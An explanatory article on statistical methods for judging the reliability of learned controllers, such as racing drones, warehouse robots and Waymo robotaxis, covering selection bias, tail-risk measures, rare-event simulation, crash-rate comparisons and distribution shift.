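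Aaesha Al Shehhi helped develop the drone that lost to Minchan Kim in January 2026. In Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, she called her team the fastest in the world that year and said the difference was Kim's ability to recover after a mistake, which a best lap time can't measure.

### What simulation predicted

MonoRace's simulator predicted completion times well and crashes poorly. The team ran each network 100 times in the simulator, varying the drone's physical properties by up to 30%. Completion time depends mainly on thrust, drag and the path flown, which the simulator modelled better than errors in the position estimate. Guido de Croon told Live Science that the team trained the networks in a "stripped-down, pure physics simulator" without vision, because the control network receives its position from a separate system.

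All six networks succeeded in about 90% of simulated runs, and M16 in 94%. M23's real success rate was similar, at 88.4%, but the team attributes most of M23's mishaps to hardware problems or development work, neither of which the simulator reproduced. Because the real and simulated failures mostly had different causes, the similar rates are no evidence that the simulator would predict another network's crash rate.

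M17's two crashes in seven flights don't by themselves contradict the simulation, because a controller with a true success rate of 90% would fail at least twice in seven flights 15% of the time. The cause of the crashes is stronger evidence against the simulation. In both, the drone's acceleration exceeded its accelerometer's 16 g limit, and the resulting false readings corrupted the position estimate. A simulator that gives the network a correct position can't produce that crash.

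During the fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes went outside the 30% range used in the simulated tests, and the drone stayed stable and finished. This lap shows that the drone can operate beyond its design limits. Bahnam and colleagues say it can do so "reliably", but they would need many such laps to show that.

### Reporting the best of several controllers

Developers usually train several versions of a controller and keep the best. The versions may differ only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. Keeping the best is sensible, but the trials used to choose it overstate how good it is, because a version can come out on top partly by luck.

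Suppose a team trains ten controllers, each with a true success rate of 60%, and tests each in 20 trials. The best of the ten will score about 76% on average, though it is no better than the others. A 95% lower confidence bound computed from its 20 trials is also unreliable. Each controller has up to a 5% chance of getting a bound above its true success rate, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is up to 40%, and the team will report the controller with the highest score.

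The best remedy is to run new trials. The team uses the first 200 trials to choose a controller, freezes it, then tests it again and reports the success rate from the new trials alone. The selection can't inflate this rate, because the new trials played no part in it. In this example, the second set would average 60%. If the controllers do differ, the chosen one will probably be better than average, and the new success rate will reflect that without exaggeration.

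If fresh trials are too expensive, the team can apply the Bonferroni correction by computing a 99.5% bound for each of the ten controllers. The bound for the best one is then safe to report. For 15 successes in 20 trials, the correction lowers the bound from 54% to 44%.

MonoRace selects for the best result at two levels, since each network's name records its best time and the team sent the network with the fastest lap to race the humans. Choosing a racer by its fastest lap is reasonable, but the names rank the networks by their best flights and omit their crashes.

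### Measuring the worst runs

A bad run is often more informative than a good one. If a builder claims one crash in 10,000 flights and the drone crashes during the first 15, that is strong evidence against the claim, since a drone that reliable would have only a 0.15% chance of crashing in 15 flights. Fifteen flights without a crash would barely support the claim, because even a drone that crashed once in 100 flights would have an 86% chance of completing all 15.

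Quantiles describe how bad the worse runs are. For example, 95% of runs have errors at or below the 95th percentile. Quantiles can also include crashes, which have no finishing time, by ranking them as worse than every finish. M17's median flight finished, but its 75th-percentile flight crashed.

A quantile doesn't show how bad the runs beyond it are. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure from finance, is the average over a chosen share of the worst runs, such as the worst 5%. Suppose two drones land near a mark and a tester knows exactly how often each misses by how much:

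| | Drone C | Drone D |
|---|---|---|
| Landings | 90% miss by 10 cm, 10% by 30 cm | 96% miss by 10 cm, 4% by 300 cm |
| Average miss | 12 cm | 21.6 cm |
| 95th percentile | 30 cm | 10 cm |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 30 cm | 242 cm |

D looks better at the 95th percentile because its rare large misses make up less than 5% of landings, but CVaR includes those misses. Someone landing a drone on a narrow platform would want C.

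Measuring these values from a short record is much harder. In 20 landings, D has a 44% chance of never missing by 300 centimetres, in which case the tester would estimate its CVaR at 10 centimetres. A guaranteed upper bound on CVaR also requires many runs and a known limit on how bad a run can be. With the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz margin used earlier for graded scores, a tester would need about 600 runs to get a bound on the worst 5% that is lower than the worst possible score.

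Bounding a quantile takes fewer runs. Each run has a 95% chance of staying at or below the 95th percentile, so the chance that 59 independent runs all do so is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The worst of the 59 therefore exceeds the 95th percentile with a probability of just over 95%, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure rule. If the slowest of 59 picks by a warehouse arm took 22 seconds, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of picks take 22 seconds or less. This method works for any shape of distribution.

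With fewer runs, the worst one bounds a lower percentile. The worst of 20 runs is a 95% upper bound on the 86th percentile, and the worst of five on the 55th.

The worst run so far is a poor guide to how bad later runs will get. If the warehouse arm makes another 1,000 picks under the same conditions, the probability that at least one will be slower than the slowest of the first 59 is 1,000/1,059, or about 94%.

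### Averages that leave out the extremes

Researchers who compare learning algorithms often want to reduce the influence of extreme runs. With only a few training runs per task, one lucky run can raise an ordinary average enough to change which algorithm appears better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is much less sensitive to a single lucky run than an ordinary average and uses more of the data than the median.

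This is sound for judging which algorithm usually trains a better controller. A researcher can discard a failed training run and start another, so one terrible result does little harm.

The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of scores, which contains the runs that matter most for safety. Suppose a drone scores 0.9 in 16 of 20 flights and crashes in the other four, scoring zero. Removing the lowest five scores removes all four crashes, so the interquartile mean is 0.9, the same as for a drone that never crashes. The ordinary average is 0.72. The same method would remove M23's five failures in 43 flights and raise its success rate to 100%.

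Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score. A safety assessor can use that plot, because its lower end still shows the crashes.

### When a tester may exclude a bad run

Testers often want to exclude a failure because the hardware was at fault. Doing so can affect the result more than any choice of statistical method. If the MonoRace team excluded all five of M23's failures, its record would become 38 successes in 38 flights, and the exact interval would move from 75–96% to 91–100%.

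Whether a run can legitimately be excluded depends first on the claim being made. A claim about a complete drone has to account for failures of its cables, sensors and motors, because the user will fly with those parts too. A claim about the control network alone can exclude only hardware faults that the network didn't help cause.

That distinction is hard to draw for the MonoRace drones. Long camera cables bent under high thrust and touched other components, which corrupted the images, mostly during hard acceleration. The accelerometer exceeded its limit because the network commanded thrusts of up to 7 g on a vibrating frame. An early network switched the motors between minimum and maximum so violently that they overheated. A gentler controller would have caused fewer of these problems, so excluding them as hardware faults would favour the aggressive networks in any comparison.

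The same rule must apply to successful runs. Across ten recorded flights, interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images, and two flights crashed. Because every flight had interference, excluding flights for that reason would leave none. Excluding only the crashes would produce a perfect record, even though the remaining flights had the same fault. Bahnam and colleagues reasonably treat the successful flights as evidence of robustness, since the drone completed the course with half its images corrupted, but they must then count the crashes as evidence too.

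A tester can safely exclude a run when something the claim doesn't cover stopped it, such as a gate falling over before take-off or a power cut in the building. The tester should write down the permitted reasons for exclusion beforehand, and someone who doesn't know how the run turned out should decide if one applies. The report should give the result both with and without the excluded runs, so that a reader who disagrees with the exclusions can use the other figure.

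Repairing a fault starts a new record, which has to exclude the earlier successes as well as the earlier failures. After the accelerometer problem appeared, the MonoRace team added a correction that replaces impossible readings with predictions from a model of the drone. M17 completed two of four flights without the correction and all three flights with it. Bahnam and colleagues report this as an improvement from 50% to 100%, but even if the correction had made no difference, both crashes would have fallen among the first four flights 29% of the time. Replaying a recorded crash gave stronger evidence for the correction, because the corrected system tracked the drone accurately as it headed into the gate. The corrected drone's record is three successes in three flights, which puts a lower bound of 37% on its reliability.

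## Rare conditions and failures the trials never show

A tester can score every trial correctly and still miss a serious weakness if the condition that exposes it never arises. For example, if a warehouse arm meets a torn bag in 2% of its picks, always drops it, and handles everything else perfectly, it has a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of completing 25 randomly drawn picks without a failure. A tester would need 149 picks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one torn bag.

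The confidence bound is still correct, since 25 successes put the failure rate below 11.3% at 95% confidence and the true rate is 2%. Random trials bound the total failure rate, including failures in conditions that did not appear, but only while those conditions stay as rare as they were during the trials. The warehouse also can't learn from these trials that torn bags cause the failures.

Even if each condition is rare, picks with at least one of them can be common. If 20 unrelated conditions like the torn bag are each present in 2% of picks, about a third of picks involve at least one. About 12 of the 20 will not appear in a test of 25 picks.

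In 1953, I. J. Good published a rule, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next trial brings a new condition. The estimate is the number of conditions seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If five kinds of packaging each turned up once in 25 picks, the next pick has about a one in five chance of involving a kind that the test has not covered. The estimate is rough because it depends on how finely the tester sorts the packaging.

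Once the tester knows about torn bags, staging them is much faster than waiting for them to appear. Fifty-nine staged picks without a failure would bound the failure rate on torn bags below 5%, whereas the tester would need about 2,950 ordinary picks to encounter 59 torn bags. But a tester can stage only the conditions somebody has thought of, and a bag torn on purpose may be easier to grip than one torn by a conveyor.

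### Rates too low to test

For some failures, the acceptable rate is so low that testing can't bound even the total failure rate tightly enough. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Even at that rate, they put the chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about 10%, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

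The zero-failure rule requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 342,000 years, to support that rate. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need 34 years, and nobody could change the software in that time.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA consider a flight computer that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, a limit ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. They treat the software as a black box that receives inputs and returns right or wrong answers. At ten inputs a second, the permitted chance of failure is about 3 in 10¹⁵ per input. The average time to the first failure would be 10 billion hours, so 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one. A single failure would give only a crude estimate of the rate.

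Butler and Finelli also considered running the tests faster than real time. This helps if inputs are rare and each takes little time to process. A system that receives one input a day, and can process it in a tenth of a second, could be tested in about 1.3 years instead of 1.1 million. They rejected this for flight control, because a flight controller needs ten or more inputs a second and its designers usually use the computer's full capacity.

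Small learned controllers have weakened that objection. If each of Swift's training steps represents a hundredth of a second, its simulator ran about 330 times faster than real time. At that speed, 1,000 workstations could simulate 3 billion hours in about a year. The remaining obstacle is that no amount of computing can establish whether the simulator reproduces the failures that matter.

Cars have a less extreme target but a similar problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, started from the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to support three different claims:

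| Claim about deaths per mile | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| 20% lower than the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first row applies the zero-failure rule again. The second requires observing about 96 deaths, because a rate's precision depends on the number of events, not directly on the miles. After k independent events, the relative standard error is about 1/√k, which is 10% for 100 events and 50% for four.

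### Testing and fixing

When a program fails, developers find the fault, repair it and test again, so perhaps the trend of improvement could substitute for the missing hours of testing. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the failures seen so far and predict the failure rate after the latest repair.

Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an earlier experiment. One program's chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six removed. If that trend continued, which is a generous assumption, the program would meet their flight-computer target after 23 repairs. But by then failures would be so rare that finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

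Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. After its 40th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units, and testing to that point had taken 22 times that long. After the 130th failure, the average had risen to 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. Returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and removing the rest takes longer and improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

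A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the new fault could do unlimited harm, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is another long run without a failure. The problem is worse for a learned controller, because retraining it on a failed case can change its behaviour in cases it used to handle.

A long run without failures is also weaker evidence of reliability than people expect. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of running another t hours without failing. Ten thousand hours without a failure therefore give no confidence that the system will run for a billion more. Stronger conclusions need evidence from outside the test, which certification allows in limited ways.

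### Weighting the dangerous runs

Simulation lets a tester choose the conditions, which can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to measure how often rare failures occur. Without that choice, simulation needs as many runs as driving does. If the failure rate P is 1 in 10,000, N such runs estimate it with a relative standard error of √((1 − P)/(N × P)). Reducing that error to 10% takes about a million runs, which would produce about 100 failures.

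With importance sampling, the tester makes dangerous conditions more frequent and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of condition x in real use and q(x) its probability in the simulated runs. The tester draws N conditions from q, runs the controller, and computes

estimate = (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here I is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The ratio p/q is the weight: a condition simulated 500 times too often counts for one five-hundredth. On average, each term equals

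Σ q(x) × I(x) × p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) × I(x) = P

The q cancels, so the estimate is right on average for any q that gives every failing condition some chance of appearing. Its variance is the average squared term minus P², divided by N:

variance = (1/N) × [Σ I(x) × p(x)²/q(x) − P²]

The variance would be zero if the tester drew only failing conditions, each in proportion to its real probability. That would require knowing every failure in advance, but even a rough guess at where the failures lie can greatly reduce the number of trials needed.

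A delivery drone might meet a severe gust on one flight in 1,000, crash in 10% of those gusts, and never crash otherwise. Its crash rate would be 1 in 10,000. If a tester puts a gust in half of the simulated flights, each gust flight is weighted by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 to correct for the extra gusts. About 5% of the simulated flights then end in a crash, and the standard error falls to 10% of the estimated crash rate after 1,900 flights, compared with a million if gusts were simulated at their natural frequency.

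The method is weak against failures the tester did not expect. Suppose the same drone also crashes whenever a low sun blinds its camera, which happens on one flight in 10,000. This doubles its true crash rate. Low sun still occurs at its natural frequency in the 1,900 runs, so there is an 83% chance that none of them includes it. The tester would then report about half the true rate, with an estimated standard error of still only about 10%. If the runs do include one calm flight with low sun, that crash has a weight of about 2, a thousand times that of a gust crash, and the estimate jumps to more than five times the true rate.

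Weights also become unstable when the tester alters many steps of a run, because each step contributes a factor and the factors multiply. If the disturbance at each of the roughly 1,750 steps in one of Swift's races contributed a factor 10% above or below 1, the average squared weight for a whole race would be about 1.01¹⁷⁵⁰, or 36 million. A few runs would therefore determine almost the entire estimate.

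### Learning when to be dangerous

Feng, Sun and colleagues addressed this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated road users by reinforcement learning. Because most moments of a drive have no bearing on whether the car crashes, they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones.

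The trained vehicles drive like ordinary traffic most of the time and occasionally do something dangerous, such as cutting in when the tested car has little room. Because they depart from normal behaviour at only a few steps, the weights stay manageable, and the weighted crash rate still estimates the rate in ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. They also used it to test a real automated car, which drove among simulated vehicles on test tracks.

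The estimate's accuracy depends on the model of ordinary traffic that supplies p. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as the model predicts, the estimated rate of crashes from cutting in will be ten times too low, however many runs the team makes. The other vehicles existed only in software, so the track tests covered the car's decisions but not whether its sensors would detect a real vehicle in rain or glare.

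### Splitting the path to a failure

Physicists developed multilevel splitting around 1950 to calculate how much radiation gets through a thick shield. It suits failures that build up in stages. The tester chooses a measure of danger, such as a drone's distance from the nearest gate frame, and sets several levels between normal flight and a collision. The procedure is then:

1. Run N simulations from the start and note the share that reach the first level.
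2. Save the state of each run at the moment it reached that level.
3. Copy the saved states until there are N again, and continue each copy with new random disturbances.
4. Note the share that reach the next level, and repeat until the last level, which is the failure.
5. Multiply the shares.

If one run in ten gets from each level to the next and there are four levels, the failure rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The relative variance of the estimate is roughly the sum of (1 − pᵢ)/(N × pᵢ) over the levels, where N is the number of runs started at each level and pᵢ is the share that passes level i. With N = 3,600, the sum is 0.01, so about 14,400 partial runs give a standard error of 10% of the estimate. Unlike importance sampling, splitting doesn't require the tester to guess which disturbances are dangerous.

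That arithmetic assumes the copies are independent, but copies of one saved state share its history. If most of the surviving runs descend from two or three ancestors, the estimate is less precise than the arithmetic implies.

The tester also has to choose a measure that rises before the failure. MonoRace's two crashes with network M17 began when hard acceleration overloaded a sensor, when the drone might still have been far from any gate. A tester who split runs by distance from the gates would have copied the wrong runs. Peak acceleration would have been a much better measure, but the team learned that from the crashes.

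### Searching for the likeliest failure

Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015 to look for failures in an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The method searches for the most probable sequence of events that leads to a failure, whereas importance sampling and splitting count failures.

The search algorithm chooses the disturbances at every step, such as a gust, a sensor error or another pilot's turn. After each simulated run, it receives a score:

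score = Σ log p(xₜ) − penalty

The sum adds the log-probabilities of the disturbances, so more likely events score higher. The penalty is zero if the run ends in a failure, and otherwise grows with the distance by which the controller avoided failure. The algorithm uses the scores to choose better disturbances in the next run. Three moderate gusts in a row that bring a drone down, each with a probability of 1%, have a combined probability of 1 in a million. The search should rank this sequence above a single violent gust with a probability of 1 in 10 million.

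Such a sequence describes a failure precisely enough for an engineer to reproduce and repair it, but it doesn't give the failure rate. The most likely sequence may have a probability of 1 in a million, while 10,000 slightly different sequences, each nearly as likely, bring the total close to 1 in 100. The number of failures found doesn't give the rate either, because the algorithm searched for failures instead of sampling at random.

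A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. The algorithm may have used all its runs to test gusts when the fault was in the camera, or the penalty may have led it towards near misses that could never become collisions. The method is most useful before a statistical test, when a team is still looking for faults and can repair them.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Real trials contain many more near misses than failures, and extreme-value theory offers a way to use the near misses to estimate how often failures will happen. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. Hydrologists use this result to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

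A tester chooses a near-miss threshold, fits the curve to the runs beyond it, and extends it to the point of failure:

failure rate ≈ ζ × (1 + ξ × d/σ)^(−1/ξ)

ζ is the share of runs that count as near misses, d is the distance from the threshold to a failure, σ sets the scale of the curve and ξ its shape. If ξ is positive, very large excesses are relatively common. If it is negative, there is a limit that no run can pass. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes ζ × e^(−d/σ).

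As an example, a drone flies a course 1,000 times without touching a gate. In 50 flights it passes within 20 centimetres of a frame, and on average it comes 4 centimetres closer than that. A collision would take the full 20 centimetres. The estimated rate depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape, ξ | Scale that fits the 4 cm average | Estimated collisions per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.8 cm | 6 |
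| 0 | 4.0 cm | 340 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 cm | 870 |

With 50 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, which is too large to distinguish between these three shapes, even though their estimates differ by a factor of about 135. The zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of 3,000 per million from the same 1,000 flights, without any assumption about near misses.

More flights would narrow the range, but they wouldn't justify extending the curve. Extending it assumes that a collision is a more extreme near miss. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to doubt this for software, where a small change in input can cause a sudden change in output, and failures come from particular combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress. For example, a camera that freezes for half a second can send the drone into a gate from the middle of its usual path, without a series of close passes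 first. Near misses are therefore a reasonable basis for estimating how often ordinary variation will cause a collision, but they are a poor guide to the total collision rate.

### Fifty million driverless miles

None of these methods removes the need to observe real failures, and one kind of learned system, the driverless car, has now had enough of them to count. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared the crashes of Waymo's cars with those of human drivers in the same urban areas.

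Waymo's cars had 64 comparable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The mileage is Waymo's own, since no other company publishes enough for such a comparison. Teoh and Kidd have previously worked with Waymo researchers on guidelines for these studies.

The hard part was deciding which crashes to compare, because federal rules required companies to report even a scraped undercarriage, while American drivers leave more than half of their crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal records from all companies and merged duplicates to get 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, were not crashes, or occurred while a person was driving, plus two with unusable descriptions, which left 736.

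Three reviewers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company name. At least two had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars. The data for human drivers excluded freeways because driverless Waymo cars did not yet use them.

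The comparison depends heavily on this judgment. If Teoh and colleagues had counted all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in their final sample, the rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human figure. Counting only the definite cases would have given 0.5, so including the "maybe" cases was the cautious choice.

Waymo's advantage would disappear only if about 139 of the 308 dismissed driverless crashes, or 45%, should have been counted. That seems unlikely. Across all companies, federal reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the dismissed crashes, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the definite ones.

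The average conceals large differences between cities:

| City | Waymo crashes | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 |

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary for the public, gives Waymo's crash rate in Austin as 4% higher than the human rate and notes that the sample was relatively small. The sample was far too small to show whether Waymo's rate was higher or lower. Waymo had two crashes in 555,000 miles, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, or about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. With one crash instead of two, Waymo's rate would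 have been almost 50% lower than the human rate.

Some of the other differences come from how the comparison was made. Arizona required drivers to report crashes with damage above $300, while the threshold in California and Texas was $1,000, so the human total for Phoenix includes more minor crashes. The human figures for San Francisco also include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city.

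Fifty million miles is also too few to show whether Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. They were in none over that distance, but at the human rate in the same data, the expected number was only about 1.1. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver to the end of June 2026. In its own comparison with human drivers on surface streets, it had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. If the human benchmark is right, the reduction would be at least 85%, even allowing for chance in so small a count.

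The extra miles have helped most in places that had few before. Waymo reports 21 million miles in Austin, with 0.52 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.25. That is about 11 crashes, enough to show a clear difference from the benchmark, although the IIHS study counted police-reportable crashes rather than injury crashes.

The choice of benchmark now affects the comparison more than chance does. Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers have 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 3.77. Waymo reasonably raises its figure to account for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 82% below its benchmark but only 55% below the IIHS figure of 1.49. The second comparison is rough, and probably unfair to Waymo, because the definitions don't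 match, but more driving would not show which benchmark is better.

Injury counts also make a car that is often empty look safer, because fewer people are inside to be hurt. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, the car had nobody inside. Waymo responds that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on having passengers, fell by the same 82%.

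The 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed if there were no deaths. But Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and says it has not driven far enough to test its fatal crash rate. At the human rate in the IIHS data, its cars would have been in about six fatal crashes. Even if they had been in only two, a fleet with the human rate would have that few 6% of the time by chance.

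These miles also come from many versions of the software, so the combined rate reflects Waymo's effect on its cities so far better than it reflects the latest release. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too little data for each, and that recent driving makes up most of the total.

### The freeway pause

Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the events that interrupted this service. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations identified and responded to closures.

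On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction in a different way, by driving between the cones from the next lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles.

Nobody could have predicted from the average crash rate that Waymo's robotaxis would drive into freeway work zones. Both the IIHS study and Waymo's own comparison leave out freeways. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that the 13 entries caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed a crash rate that included freeways. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that federal data listed only four incidents on or near freeways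 around Phoenix at the time of the recall, none of them in a construction zone.

The 13 entries happened on three days. Human drivers have different weaknesses, but every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so one unfamiliar arrangement of cones can mislead seven of them in a day. If one of those entries had ended in a collision with a road crew, the others that day could have too. If crashes cluster in the same way, intervals that treat each event as independent, including those for the crash rates above, are too narrow.

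In the same month, Waymo issued a separate recall because its software had failed to keep cars out of flooded roads. It also suspended all service in Atlanta while it worked on detecting flooded roads, according to *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026). By the end of June, its cars had driven a total of 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, with an injury crash rate 87% below its benchmark.

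Waymo started installing the corrected software on 16 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Public freeway rides returned on 29 July, first in Phoenix (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). The number of construction zones the cars approach is a better measure for judging the correction than miles driven, because most freeway miles contain no roadworks. By the zero-failure rule, it would take about 3,000 approaches without an entry to show that the new software enters fewer than one closed zone in 1,000. Those approaches would have to cover enough different sites that a single layout of cones doesn't decide the result.

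## When conditions of use differ from conditions of test

A trial record covers only the conditions that occurred in the trials. Waymo's crash rates, for example, left out freeways. How much a tester can say about other conditions depends on how they differ from those tested. In use, the controller may meet the same conditions in different proportions, or conditions that no trial included. Its own behaviour may also lead it into situations it never reached during the trials.

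### The same conditions in a new mix

Suppose a delivery robot succeeds in 86 of 90 test runs by day and 7 of 10 at night, or 93% overall. If its owner plans to use it equally often by day and at night, the expected success rate in use is the average of the day rate (95.6%) and the night rate (70%), which is 82.8%.

This correction, called reweighting, works for any number of conditions. Let p(x) be the share of condition x in use, q(x) its share in the trials, and s(x) the success rate under that condition. Then

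success rate in use = Σ p(x) × s(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × s(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the trials, weighted by p(x)/q(x) as in importance sampling. A day run has a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and a night run has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5.

The price is a loss of precision, because ten night runs now determine half of the result. A common formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted trials that would be about as informative, is

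effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Here the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 278, so the 100 runs have an effective sample size of 100²/278, or about 36. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this formula as a popular heuristic and says that weighting makes results less reliable. More day runs would hardly help, since the effective size cannot exceed 40 with only ten night runs. Ten more night runs would raise it to about 65.

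Even 36 is too high for this robot, because the formula assumes that results vary equally under all conditions, and this robot's results vary more at night than during the day. Allowing for that, its 100 runs are worth about 27.

The formula can also mislead when there are no failures. If all 100 runs had succeeded, applying the zero-failure rule to 36 trials would put the failure rate in use below 8%. But a robot that never fails by day and fails in 26% of night runs would still complete all ten night runs 5% of the time, and its failure rate in use would be 13%. The safe bound is therefore 13%, compared with 3% if use had matched the test mix.

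*KMM-CP* (2026) states the two assumptions behind reweighting. The controller must perform the same way under a given condition in use as it did in the trials, and every condition of use must appear in the trials. A tester who ran the night trials in a lit car park can't reweight them to predict performance on an unlit lane, because the lighting differs even though both count as "night". A tester could reweight Waymo's crash rates by city for a new mix of the same cities, but not for a city where Waymo has never driven.

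### Conditions with no trials

If a condition never occurred in the trials, no weight can make up for it. The cautious approach is to assume that the controller always fails there. Let b be the upper bound on the failure rate under the tested conditions and u the untested share of use. The bound for all use is then

(1 − u) × b + u

Under the zero-failure rule, 299 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1%. If 5% of use occurs under untested conditions, the bound rises to 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%, because the controller could fail every time under those conditions. More trials under the original conditions cannot bring the bound below 5%.

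The tester usually has to estimate the untested share too. Suppose the tester draws 299 past jobs at random from a log and finds that the trials covered the conditions of all of them. Then, at 95% confidence, less than 1% of such jobs fall outside the tested conditions. Adding the 1% bound from the 299 perfect trials puts the overall failure rate below 2%, at 90% confidence because either bound could be wrong. The log can't include conditions that have not arisen yet, such as next year's packaging.

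A controller will rarely fail every time it meets a new condition. But any failure rate below 100% for the untested share of use comes from an engineer's judgement, and the report should label it as such.

### Bounds for a limited change

A tester can also avoid listing the untested conditions by assuming that the mix of conditions in use differs from the mix in the tests by no more than a stated distance. The bound on the failure rate is then the highest rate that any mix within that distance could produce, even one chosen by an opponent.

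Total variation measures the distance between the two mixes as the largest difference in any event's probability between them. Failure is an event, so a distance of 5 percentage points can raise a 1% failure rate to at most 6%. This nearly matches the earlier answer, because making 5% of use completely new moves the mix by up to 5 percentage points.

Assuming a limit on the ratio of each condition's frequency in use to its frequency in the trials can give a tighter bound. If no condition is more than twice as common in use as in the trials, the failure rate can at most double, from 1% to 2%. The assumption fails if a condition appears in use but not in the trials, because its ratio is infinite.

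The Wasserstein distance measures how far the conditions would have to move to turn the mix in testing into the mix in use. Suppose the distance between the winds in testing and in use is 3 metres per second, and each extra metre per second adds at most 2 centimetres to a drone's landing error. The average error can then rise by at most 6 centimetres. But if the drone crashes as soon as the wind passes some threshold, a tiny shift in wind can change the outcome, so the distance alone gives no useful bound on the crash rate.

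### Measuring the change

These bounds depend on the distance between test and use conditions, which generally can't be measured before the controller goes into use. Even deciding what to measure is difficult. A limit of 5 percentage points on that distance is therefore an assumption about the future that the test trials can't confirm.

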